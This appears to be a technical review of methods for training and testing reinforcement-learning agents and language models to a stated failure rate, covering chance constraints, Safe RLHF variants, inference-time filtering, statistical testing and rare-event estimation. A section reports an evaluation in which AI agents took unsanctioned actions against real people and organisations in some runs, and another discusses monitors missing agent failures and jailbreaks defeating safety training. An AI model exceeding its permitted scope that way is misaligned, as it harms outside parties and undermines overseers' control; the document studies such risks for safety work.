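- In IcyLake, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid. Each visit to an icy tile costs 1, with d = 5.5.

Tangri and Calliess compared Canary with four other algorithms and trained each with 30 different random seeds per environment. The allowed failure probability was always 2%. Each cell below gives the average failure rate in the second half of training, the share of seeds whose failure rate was at most 2%, and the average reward.

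| Algorithm and what it constrains | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO: nothing | 69.4% / 0% / 1,321 | 51.2% / 0% / 69.0 | 30.8% / 0% / 1.00 |
| CPO: the failure indicator | 3.0% / 0% / 203 | 6.0% / 0% / 12.1 | 4.1% / 7% / 0.96 |
| CPPO: CVaR, with an adjustable penalty | 4.8% / 3% / 48 | 4.5% / 47% / 7.3 | 35.4% / 0% / 1.00 |
| CVaR-CPO: CVaR, with small updates | 3.8% / 0% / 123 | 1.5% / 87% / 6.4 | 2.0% / 53% / 0.93 |
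| Canary: Cantelli | 0.2% / 100% / 81 | 1.1% / 87% / 4.0 | 1.6% / 87% / 0.67 |

Canary had the lowest average failure rate in every environment, and 82 of its 90 policies met the 2% limit. Only two of the 90 policies trained on the failure indicator met it, even though a designer would want a stricter limit for serious harm. CPPO's weak results don't seem to be due to poor tuning, since it was the only algorithm whose settings Tangri and Calliess chose by a search. On IcyLake, all 12 settings they tried gave failure rates between 32% and 37%.

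On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO complied as often as Canary and earned more on average, although its rewards varied considerably between seeds. Canary also gave up a lot of reward on EcoAnt, where it earned 81. CPO earned 203 there and exceeded the limit by only one percentage point. The best policy with a failure rate of exactly 2% might earn much more than 81, but the experiments don't show how much. In a separate test on IcyLake with other values of δ, Canary's failure rates settled between a quarter and a half of the permitted level.

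Canary's trained policies met the 2% limit on EcoAnt and PointGoal, but all 60 violated Cantelli's condition, the condition that would have guaranteed this. Their typical margins were 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations, respectively, rather than the required 7. At those margins, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the failure rates are at most about 2.6% and 3.8%. The actual rates were lower because the inequality is loose for these cost distributions.

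Assuming normally distributed costs would have been much worse. With the same margins, a normal distribution predicts failure rates of around one in a billion on EcoAnt and one in ten million on PointGoal, but the policies failed in 0.2% and 1.1% of runs, respectively.

### When harm is rare

Canary's main advantage is a steadier signal. Let f be the probability that a run has any cost at all. Tangri and Calliess show that, under certain assumptions, the relative variance of the Cantelli estimates is proportional to 1/(fN), compared with 1/(pN) for the failure indicator and 1/(δN) for CVaR. On EcoAnt, the robot uses energy on every run, so f is 1 and the relative variance doesn't grow as δ shrinks. In measurements on IcyLake, the relative variance rose for the failure indicator and CVaR as δ fell but stayed flat for Cantelli, as the theory predicts.

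The advantage disappears when f is no larger than δ, because CVaR then uses every run that has a cost, as Cantelli does. For catastrophic harm, f is typically tiny. If the only cost is for deleting a customer's sole copy of a file, and the agent does this once in 10,000 runs, then f and p are both 1/10,000. The Cantelli estimates are then as noisy as the failure indicator, and Cantelli's condition is stricter.

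Frequent costs aren't enough either. Suppose a policy's cost is 1 in most runs but 1,000 in one run out of 10,000, with d = 100 and δ = 1/100,000. Every run has a cost, so f = 1, but about 90% of batches of 1,000 runs contain no catastrophe. In those batches the estimated variance is 0 and the policy seems to satisfy Cantelli's condition easily, although it fails ten times as often as δ allows. Tangri and Calliess exclude such cases by assuming that the spread of the costs, relative to their average size, stays bounded as failures become rarer. The method therefore suits harm that builds up from ordinary costs, such as a battery running down, where a typical run indicates how close the policy is to the limit, but not a rare disaster that ordinary runs give no sign of.

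### Forbidding failure and rewarding progress

A designer can also require the probability of failure to be zero, P(C > d) = 0, which is called an almost-sure constraint. Any policy that satisfies it also satisfies the chance constraint for every δ, so this is another safe approximation. *Sauté RL* (Sootla et al., 2022) pursues this through state augmentation, adding the remaining part of the budget d to what the agent observes. Once the budget runs out, a large penalty replaces the ordinary reward. A standard learning algorithm can then train on the new reward without a separate constraint.

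This works well when the agent controls the cost. If it has three units of energy left, it can learn not to take an action that uses four. But if bad luck can cause a failure whatever the agent does, no policy satisfies the constraint, and the agent just weighs the penalty for harm against its reward. The agent must also experience failures to learn that they are penalised, so a rare disaster with no warning is as hard to learn about as before.

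Another approach gives the agent a denser signal about a single event. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers tasks such as driving a warehouse vehicle to a loading dock without hitting anyone. The agent should minimise its running cost while succeeding with probability at least 1 − δ, where success means reaching the goal without first entering an unsafe state.

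The natural value function is 1 at the goal, 0 in unsafe states, and γ times the expected next value everywhere else. This gives a lower bound on the success probability, but the agent receives no information until it reaches the goal. If the goal is difficult to reach, an agent that is also trained to save energy may learn to stay near its starting point. Pan and colleagues therefore add a function of the state, for example one based on the distance to the goal, so that unsuccessful runs are informative too. They prove that the new value function still gives a lower bound on the success probability.

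However, discounting understates late successes as well as late harm. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always succeeds after exactly 100 steps gets a lower bound of only about 37% on its success probability. To correct for this, Pan and colleagues divide by the average discount over successful runs. This correction is approximate, so it gives an estimate of the success probability, not a guaranteed lower bound. In simulated robot tasks, the trained policies consistently met the required success rates and had lower costs than those from earlier methods. The paper proves convergence only to a policy that is locally optimal for the corrected objective, not for the original probability constraint.

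## Can language models be trained to a stated failure rate?

In the simplest setup, a language model takes one action per run. The user's prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and a harmful response is a failure. Each run can then fail at most once, so an ordinary expected-cost constraint can enforce p ≤ δ if the designer can score each response as harmful or harmless. These scores are hard to obtain because training produces far more responses than people can read. Another model has to score them, and most methods constrain some statistic of that model's scores instead of the rate of harmful responses.

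### Safe RLHF constrains an average

Developers commonly adjust language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred response a higher score. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for diverging too far from the original model.

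A single score mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, and the two can conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, therefore had crowdworkers rank responses separately on each. A reward model learns the helpfulness ranking and a cost model learns the harm ranking, by fitting

P(people judge response 1 more harmful than response 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(C₂ − C₁))

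Only the difference between the two costs matters here, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well, and a cost of zero has no meaning. To give zero a meaning, Dai and colleagues also asked whether each response was harmful in itself, and trained the cost model to give harmful responses positive costs and harmless ones negative costs.

They first stated the goal as C ≤ 0 for every response to every prompt, which sets the allowed failure probability to zero. Because this is difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they replaced it with an average:

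maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ b

The designer can lower b to make harmful responses rarer, but no value of b corresponds to a particular failure rate. Markov's inequality doesn't apply because costs here can be negative, which lets a very harmless response offset a harmful one. If 99% of responses cost +0.01 and 1% cost −1, the average is slightly below zero, so the policy satisfies E[C] ≤ 0 even though the cost model classifies 99% of its responses as harmful.

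Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and added prompts from deliberate attacks in the second and third rounds. The share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Nobody had set 2.45% as a target, though, and the figure depends on the evaluation prompts, many of which were chosen to provoke harmful responses.

### High confidence in the average

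Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test to Safe RLHF. Their algorithm, HC-RLHF, divides the prompts into two sets. It trains on the first set under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, then runs the trained model on the second set and computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost:

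average cost + t × σ/√m

Here σ is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of test prompts, and t depends on the confidence required. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The algorithm is guaranteed to have probability at most α of returning a model whose average cost exceeds the limit. The paper calls this probability δ, which can be confusing because it describes how often the whole training procedure fails, not how often the model gives a harmful response. The probability is taken over which prompts end up in the data and which responses the model samples.

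Suppose 90% of a model's responses have a harm score of −2 and 10% have a score of +15. The mean is −0.3 and the standard deviation is 5.1. With 4,000 test prompts and α = 0.1, the upper bound on the mean is about −0.2, so the model passes a limit of zero even though a tenth of its responses count as harmful. More test data would make it more certain to pass, because the margin added to the mean shrinks as the number of prompts m grows. The margin in Cantelli's inequality is also a multiple of the standard deviation, but it doesn't shrink with more data because it allows for bad outcomes as well as error in estimating the mean.

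In the main test of the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues set α to 0.1 and ran HC-RLHF 30 times on resampled training sets of 1,000 examples. No run returned a model that broke the average-cost limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, there would be only about a 4% chance of no failures in 30 independent runs, so the result supports the guarantee, although resampled sets aren't fully independent. In a separate comparison with one run per setting, HC-RLHF met all five cost limits, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest.

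The proof assumes that the average test cost is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples. If costs are bounded, a different inequality makes this assumption unnecessary.

### Constraining the tail during training

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average-cost constraint with RAD, a method that compares the trained model's whole cost distribution with that of a reference model. If the trained model is better in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance, then for every cost level d, its probability of exceeding d, P(C > d), is no higher than the reference model's.

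However, the limit depends on how often the reference model's responses are harmful. In the experiments, the cost model classified 45% of the reference model's responses as harmful, so dominance alone would guarantee only p ≤ 45%.

RAD's constraint is also weaker than dominance. If each model's responses are sorted from least to most costly and compared rank by rank, the constraint requires the average reduction in cost, counting any increase as zero, to be at least 10. A model that cut costs by 12 in the lowest nine-tenths of its distribution would score 10.8 and pass, even if it raised costs by 50 in the worst tenth. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the risk reduction they prove depends on such increases disappearing, and report that the increases typically approach zero by the end of training.

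RAD can give more weight to some ranks than others. Weighting the worst ranks corresponds to CVaR, and weighting a single rank corresponds to value-at-risk, which is the version closest to a chance constraint. With the CVaR weighting, the cost model classified 97% of responses as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. With the value-at-risk weighting, the figure was 88%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across training runs.

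*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) uses a chance constraint to preserve a model's safety training while it is fine-tuned for a new task. For each of 5,000 example prompts paired with a safe response, let C be the amount by which fine-tuning lowers the log-probability that the model gives to that response. The constraint is P(C > d) ≤ δ, where the probability is the fraction of examples for which C exceeds d. In the main experiments, d is 0.1, which is roughly a 10% fall in the response's probability, and δ is 5%.

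As a safe approximation, Entesari and Fazlyab replace the 0-or-1 violation indicator with

max(1 + 10 × (C − 0.1), 0) = max(10C, 0)

Requiring the average of this to be at most 0.05 is the same as requiring the average of max(C, 0) to be at most 0.005. This is the Markov condition, a cap of δ × d on an average, applied only to the falls. The method therefore enforces an average, but a rise in probability on one example can't cancel a fall on another. At each step, training follows the ordinary fine-tuning direction unless that would move the constraint towards violation too fast, in which case it makes the smallest correction that prevents this. The guarantee requires exact gradients and can fail when they are estimated from small batches.

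To test the method, Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned three models on data in which half the examples were harmful. They then gave each model 700 harmful prompts and had an automatic classifier judge the responses. Between 34% and 79% were harmful, depending on the model and task. Before fine-tuning, the rates for the three models were 35%, 55% and 79%, and fine-tuning without protection raised them to between 55% and 92%. The method therefore kept the models close to their existing behaviour. But the 5% limit applies only to how many examples may get noticeably worse, so a model that was already unsafe can satisfy it.

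The example responses are also an imperfect stand-in for safe behaviour. Before the main experiment, Entesari and Fazlyab trained each model on the 5,000 safe responses. This raised the harmful-response rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 55% to 79% and that of the larger Qwen model from 43% to 55%.

### Controlling responses after training

Other methods control which responses a model gives without changing its parameters. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) treat each token (a word or part of a word) as an action with its own safety cost. As in Sauté RL, they track a safety budget and penalise exceeding it, to keep the total cost within the budget with probability one.

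Staying within a cost budget almost surely is more realistic for text than for a robot. Once the prompt is fixed, the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token, so random events in the outside world can't use up the budget. Ji and colleagues prove that if the penalised problem has an optimal policy with finite cost, that policy stays within the budget almost surely. The proof also assumes that costs are never negative, so later tokens can't restore budget that has been used.

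The working system, InferenceGuard, only approximates this policy. It generates several possible continuations, uses a small trained network to predict which will stay within the budget, keeps the most promising ones, and repeats. It can miss a safe response if none appears among the samples or if the network predicts wrongly. With Alpaca-7B, 91.04% of responses stayed within the budget, so about 9% failed despite a theoretical failure probability of zero. With Beaver-v3, the model that Safe RLHF produced after three rounds, every response stayed within the budget.

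Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, use human ratings to decide how strictly to filter responses. An automatic scorer rates each response for toxicity, and the system rejects any response above a cut-off. The procedure for choosing the cut-off is as follows:

1. Generate a set of responses to each of many calibration prompts, and have people rate them all.
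2. For each possible cut-off, record the worst human rating among the responses to each prompt that the scorer would let through.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the value-at-risk or CVaR of these worst ratings.
4. Choose the loosest cut-off for which this bound, and the bound for every stricter cut-off, stays within the target.

In use, the system samples responses until one scores below the cut-off. With value-at-risk, the resulting bound is a chance constraint in which C is the human rating and d is the target. The bound holds for any language model and any scorer, provided that new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. A poor scorer makes the system reject more responses, which takes more computing time.

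Chen and colleagues tested tails of 50%, 25% and 10%, so the smallest δ was 10%, with 95% confidence over the choice of calibration prompts. The measured value-at-risk was very close to its target. The "human" ratings in this experiment came from an existing toxicity classifier, and a deliberately biased version of that classifier served as the automatic scorer.

Much smaller values of δ would be harder to guarantee. The main guarantee holds only in the limit of many calibration prompts. Chen and colleagues also consider methods that are valid for any sample size, but with the experiment's 6,000 calibration prompts, the simplest gives no useful bound on the worst 1.8% of cases.

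An average over prompts can also hide prompts that always fail. If one prompt in 100 always produces a harmful response and the others never do, p is 1%, but a user who finds the bad prompt gets a harmful response every time. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) limits the probability of a hallucination, a fabricated or unsupported claim, separately for each prompt, so the only randomness is in the model's sampling. The method generates independent responses to the same prompt, counts the hallucinations, and computes a confidence interval that remains valid at every sample size, so it can check the result after each response. This bounds a real failure probability if hallucinations can be detected reliably, but it requires many responses. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate for a single prompt is below 1% takes about 300 responses,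 even if none of them contains a hallucination.

### The judge and the prompts

The number a designer sets in these methods is rarely the rate at which users will encounter harm. The table compares the quantity each method limited with the result its developers measured.

| Method | What the designer limited | Who judged the responses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Average cost | Crowdworkers | 2.45% harmful |
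| HC-RLHF | Average cost, with a 10% chance of error | The cost model used in training | 1–3% harmful |
| RAD with CVaR weighting | Cost relative to a reference model | The cost model used in training | 3% harmful |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Share of examples that get worse: 5% | A separate classifier | 34–79% harmful |
| InferenceGuard | Probability of exceeding the budget: 0 | The cost model used for the budget | 9% and 0% over budget |
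| Conformal control | Probability of exceeding the toxicity target: 10% | A classifier standing in for people | Very close to target |

When the same cost model guides training and judges the result, its mistakes don't show up in the measured failure rate. The combined cost model from Safe RLHF classified about 86% of test responses correctly. Suppose a model of this accuracy filters 1,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 86 of the harmful responses, misses 14, and wrongly rejects 126 harmless ones. If it then judges the remaining 788, the measured failure rate is zero, but the true rate is 1.8%. A designer who wants a rate of 0.1% can't tell from this judge whether the system meets it. Human labels have limits too. In the same study, the crowdworkers' agreement rate on safety was only 67%.

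HC-RLHF and RAD train their cost models only on comparisons, without the labels that tied a cost of zero to the boundary between harmful and harmless responses. They still count a response as harmful if its cost is above zero. Because that zero point is now arbitrary, moving it would change the reported rates even if the responses stayed the same.

Independent judges found smaller improvements. GPT-4o-mini compared responses from RAD's CVaR version and Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. It judged RAD's response less harmful 29% of the time and Safe RLHF's 25%, and called the rest ties. The gap was smaller than the standard deviations between runs. For HC-RLHF, GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts and preferred HC-RLHF's on harmlessness 46% of the time and Safe RLHF's 29%. These comparisons measure the models' relative safety and don't give a failure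 rate for any of them.

A guarantee on the failure rate depends on the prompts as much as on the judge. Chittepu and colleagues warn that HC-RLHF's guarantee can weaken if harmful requests become more common or users learn to rephrase them to avoid detection. Chen and colleagues likewise limit their guarantee to prompts drawn from the calibration distribution, and Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training) to future work. Some users of a public system search for prompts that make it fail, so the distribution of prompts it receives depends partly on its weaknesses.

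### From single responses to conversations and agents

The experiments in the table all scored single responses. *TRACE* (2026) points out that over a conversation, small probabilities of an unsafe response at each turn can accumulate into a large one. Earlier turns can also lead the model into situations that its training didn't cover.

*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends Safe RLHF to interactions with no fixed end, which it models as a discounted constrained MDP. Its method learns from people's preferences without fitting a reward model and provably converges to a global optimum. It still constrains the expected discounted cost, not the probability of a harmful conversation.

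Training can expose people to harmful responses, because this kind of method tries altered versions of the policy to see which ones people prefer. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy that runs during training, including these trial versions, to satisfy the harmlessness constraints with high probability. As with HC-RLHF, this is the probability that the constraints hold, and a policy that satisfies them may still produce some harmful responses.

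When an agent uses tools, its failures affect a computer system and may not show in the agent's text. A command to delete a folder is harmless if the folder contains temporary files and serious if it contains a customer's only copy of a document. A cost model given only the command would score both cases the same. To train the file agent to a stated rate of data loss, the designer would need to judge whole trajectories, including the state of the files after the agent finishes.

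## How many tests show that the bound holds?

Most of the training methods above limit a stand-in for the failure probability p, and those that target p directly can still leave it above the bound. The designer therefore has to test the finished policy. The simplest test is to run it many times under the conditions of use and count the failures.

### The 3/δ rule

Suppose a policy's failure probability is exactly δ and the test runs are independent. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nδ) when δ is small. If the designer wants such a policy to pass at most 5% of the time, n must satisfy

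e^(−nδ) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(20)/δ ≈ 3/δ

A policy that fails more often than δ is even less likely to pass. A designer therefore needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to support a bound of one in a thousand with 95% confidence, and about 3 million for one in a million. If each run takes ten minutes, 3 million runs take 57 years on one machine, or three weeks on a thousand.

If one of the 3,000 runs fails, the test no longer supports the bound, though it doesn't show that p is above 0.1% either. A longer test can allow for a failure. If p = δ, the chance of at most one failure in n runs is about e^(−nδ) × (1 + nδ), which falls to 5% at n ≈ 4.7/δ. The table extends the calculation to more failures. Its last column gives the chance that a policy four times safer than required, with p = δ/4, passes each test.

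| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Runs for δ = 0.1% | Chance that a policy with p = δ/4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/δ | 3,000 | 47% |
| 1 | 4.7/δ | 4,700 | 67% |
| 2 | 6.3/δ | 6,300 | 79% |
| 5 | 10.5/δ | 10,500 | 95% |

The shortest test rejects this policy more often than not, even though the policy comfortably meets the bound. To pass the zero-failure test 95% of the time, a policy would need a probability of harm nearly 60 times smaller than δ.

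The designer must choose a row before testing. Someone who plans for 3,000 runs, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4,700 gets two chances to pass. A policy with p = δ then passes about 8% of the time instead of 5%.

The 95% also refers to how often the test rejects policies that break the bound, not to how likely a policy that passes is to meet it. Suppose that, of 100 policies tested, 90 have a failure probability just above δ and the other ten never fail. The ten all pass, but so do about four or five of the 90, so nearly a third of the policies that pass break the bound.

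### Testing many candidates

Training often produces many candidate policies, and picking the one with the best test results makes it more likely that an unsafe policy passes by luck. If 100 candidates all have p = δ, each has a 5% chance of completing 3/δ runs without a failure. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

To keep the overall chance of error at 5%, the designer can allow each of the 100 candidates only a 0.05% chance of passing by luck. This requires e^(−nδ) ≤ 0.0005, or n ≈ 7.6/δ. For δ = 0.1%, each candidate needs 7,600 runs, for a total of 760,000.

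Fewer runs are needed if the designer chooses one candidate by any method and then tests only that one on 3/δ fresh runs. This advantage disappears if the designer tries the next-best candidate each time one fails, because each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck.

Lu and Yi check a trained policy on 2 × ln(2m/ζ)/ρ² fresh runs per constraint, where m is the number of constraints, ρ the margin and ζ the allowed chance of error. For one constraint, 95% confidence and ρ = δ = 0.1%, this comes to about 7.4 million runs instead of 3,000. Unlike an exact binomial calculation, the formula doesn't make use of the smaller variance of rare failures.

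### Ten affected runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models for the government. According to its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, agents in one cybersecurity evaluation of seven models took unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

If we count each of those ten runs as a failure, the observed failure rate is 10 out of 122, or 8.2%. A standard 95% interval for the true failure probability is about 4% to 15%. It contains every probability that would give at least a 2.5% chance of ten or more failures in 122 runs and at least a 2.5% chance of ten or fewer.

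This interval estimates how often this particular mix of models would take such actions on the same challenge under the same conditions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 failed in nine of its 43 runs, a rate of 21% with an interval of about 10% to 36%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in one of 35 runs, with an interval of 0.1% to 15%. The other five models had no failures in a total of 44 runs. The overall rate of 8.2% would have been quite different if AISI had divided the runs differently among the models.

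The interval also doesn't estimate the failure rate in public use. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable within the intended scope. AISI says it does not yet know how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so if only actual harm counts as failure, there were no failures in 122 runs, and the 3/δ rule gives an upper bound of about 2.5%. This evaluation also became public because something went wrong in it, so including AISI's other evaluations in the average might give a rate much lower than 8.2%. AISI is now auditing those evaluations for similar behaviour.

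### The limits of reliability testing

Software engineers faced the same problem with flight-control software, where the usual target is about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In 1993, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could not establish this level of reliability. By the 3/δ rule, it would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 34 years with ten thousand copies running in parallel.

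Combining several less reliable parts can make harm much rarer if their failures are independent. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in one run out of 1,000, and a separate monitor misses one attempt in 1,000. Harm then occurs in one run out of a million, but only if the monitor's misses are independent of what the agent attempts. If the agent's rare failures are also the hardest for the monitor to detect, the true rate could be close to one in 1,000. Butler and Finelli pointed out that engineers cannot assume this independence, and that demonstrating it takes about as much testing as demonstrating the reliability of the whole system.

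Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if we know almost nothing about a system except that it has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it survives another t hours is only about one half. If we treat every failure rate as equally plausible beforehand, the probability of surviving a further u hours after t hours without a failure is t/(t + u), which is one half when u = t. They also considered other evidence, such as good engineering practice, and concluded that it helps but isn't enough to demonstrate ultrahigh dependability.

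These arguments apply to tests that treat the system as a black box and sample its ordinary behaviour. Researchers have tried to do better by making failures more common in testing, looking inside the model, and extrapolating from its near failures.

### Making failures more common

Adversarial search looks for situations in which the system fails. It often finds them much faster than random testing, but it doesn't show how often they occur. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato and colleagues (2018) combined the search with an estimate of the failure rate. They trained a predictor of failure on data from weaker versions of an agent, which fail more often, and used it to choose dangerous starting conditions for the final agent. They then corrected the estimate for this choice. In simulated driving and humanoid control, this method estimated failure rates orders of magnitude faster than random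 testing.

The correction is called importance sampling. Let P(x) be the probability of a run x under the conditions of interest, and Q(x) its probability under conditions altered to produce more failures. The tester draws n runs from Q and computes

estimate of p = (1/n) × Σ [P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)] × fail(xᵢ)

where fail(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure that the altered conditions make 5,000 times more likely counts as only 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimate is correct on average provided that Q can produce every failure that P can.

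For language models, one way to alter the conditions is to alter the model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made unsafe versions of five safety-trained models by adding a vector to their internal activations that makes them less likely to refuse. With these versions, they matched estimates from ordinary sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. They also showed that one response per prompt isn't enough. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response in 10,000 random samples each.

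The evidence for this accuracy doesn't extend to much rarer events. The reference estimates used 10,000 ordinary samples, and the comparison excluded requests with no harmful samples among them. The method also requires the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. The experiments covered only single responses.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probabilities of even rarer events by training the model's weights to make the event more likely. The training uses a smooth signal of progress towards the event, so it doesn't need examples of the event itself. It also limits how far the model is altered when a few samples start to dominate the estimate. Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. For events that depend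 on which tokens appear in the output, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than ordinary sampling, even with training included.

The estimates were still rough. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of estimates based on 128 samples fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Yang and colleagues want to measure agent failures such as deleting a production database, but they tested only events in generated text, on models with at most about 2.6 billion parameters.

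Importance sampling can also miss a whole type of failure. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 responses, and half of the failures are type A and half are type B. The altered model produces A in half of its responses but B only once in a million. A batch of 500 samples then contains about 250 A failures, which correctly add about 0.005% to the estimate. But 99.95% of batches contain no B failures, so their estimates are about half the true value. In the remaining batches, a single B failure has a weight of 50 and adds ten percentage points. The estimate is therefore correct on average but too low in almost every batch, and the error can't be detected from a typical batch.

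The tester can guard against this by drawing half the samples from the original model. But a type of failure that the altered model never produces then appears at only half its natural rate, so ruling it out at level δ takes about 6/δ samples, twice as many as ordinary testing. Importance sampling therefore reduces the number of tests needed for failures that the tester knows how to provoke, but not for others.

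### Splitting promising runs

Another way to produce more failures is to copy runs that seem to be heading towards one. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) does this without altering the model. The algorithm generates many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the partial responses by how likely they seem to end in failure. Suppose one of 100 partial responses looks dangerous. The algorithm might replace it with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.01/50, and keep 50 of the other 99, each with a weight of 0.99/50. The total weight is still 1, and the copies then continue independently. The final estimate is the total weight of the responses that fail, and it is correct on average however the algorithm forms the groups.

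The grouping does affect the noise. For one prompt on a small story-writing model, the reference failure rate was about 1.2 in 100,000. Grouping first by the model's internal activations and later by a toxicity score required roughly half as many samples as ordinary sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was less efficient than ordinary sampling, because it is hard to predict how a story will end from its opening words.

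Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation of the estimates was larger than the failure rate. The reference rate was also uncertain, because only about 13 of roughly a million ordinary samples failed. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000, so small differences in accuracy between the methods are hard to interpret. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues' estimates came within 26% of the reference rates for harmful responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but those rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, which ordinary sampling can measure.

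*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) takes a related approach, using a random walk through possible responses, favouring those with unusual scores. The paper describes the field as still in its infancy. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, it found none.

### Looking inside the model

All these methods have to produce at least some failures. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked whether a model's internal activations could be used to estimate the probability of a failure that no test has produced. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but it is easy to estimate that code's probability by treating the codes as random.

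Wu and Hilton tested the idea on models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random, and the model always chose its most likely next token. A "failure" meant that the model chose a particular token, which had a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) times, whereas Wu and Hilton used 2³² (about 4 billion) runs to establish the true probabilities.

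The main method that uses the model's internals splits each recorded activation into two parts that are uncorrelated across inputs. It combines the first part from one input with the second part from another, which turns 65,000 real activations into about 4 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which is stronger than being uncorrelated.

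Importance sampling over inputs gave better estimates than this method, and both did better than ordinary sampling. But the comparison overstated the accuracy of all the methods, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's results using the known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a developer estimating an unknown failure rate doesn't have these probabilities.

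Without the adjustment, the methods err in different ways. Parulekar and Liu found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them. The method that recombines activations tended to overestimate the probability, especially for the rarest tokens. Their own method copies and perturbs activations that come close to producing the token. It was less biased overall, but its errors varied more from token to token.

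The best method depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalized. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method usually did best. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older method did better because it tended to overestimate. Someone certifying a limit on harm would usually prefer an overestimate, which may lead them to reject a safe system, to an underestimate, which may lead them to approve a dangerous one. But a method that tends to overestimate on these small models isn't guaranteed to give an upper bound on any other model. Wu and Hilton also acknowledge that single tokens are unrealistic as failures, because developers could filter them out, whereas the failures that matter probably involve long outputs and interaction with the outside world.

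### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A developer who has tested a thousand prompts may want to know about the worst of a hundred thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts by measuring the probability that each test prompt produces the harmful behaviour. These probabilities are useful even if every sampled response was harmless, because they distinguish a prompt that would produce the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts from one that would produce it once in a billion.

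Suppose only one prompt in n has a probability above q. Based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, Jones and colleagues assume that the score −ln(−ln q) increases linearly with ln n for large n. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger n.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a harm probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the assumed pattern, it shrinks by another third each time we consider prompts ten times rarer, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The worst of 10,000 prompts should therefore produce harm about 0.2% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7% of the time.

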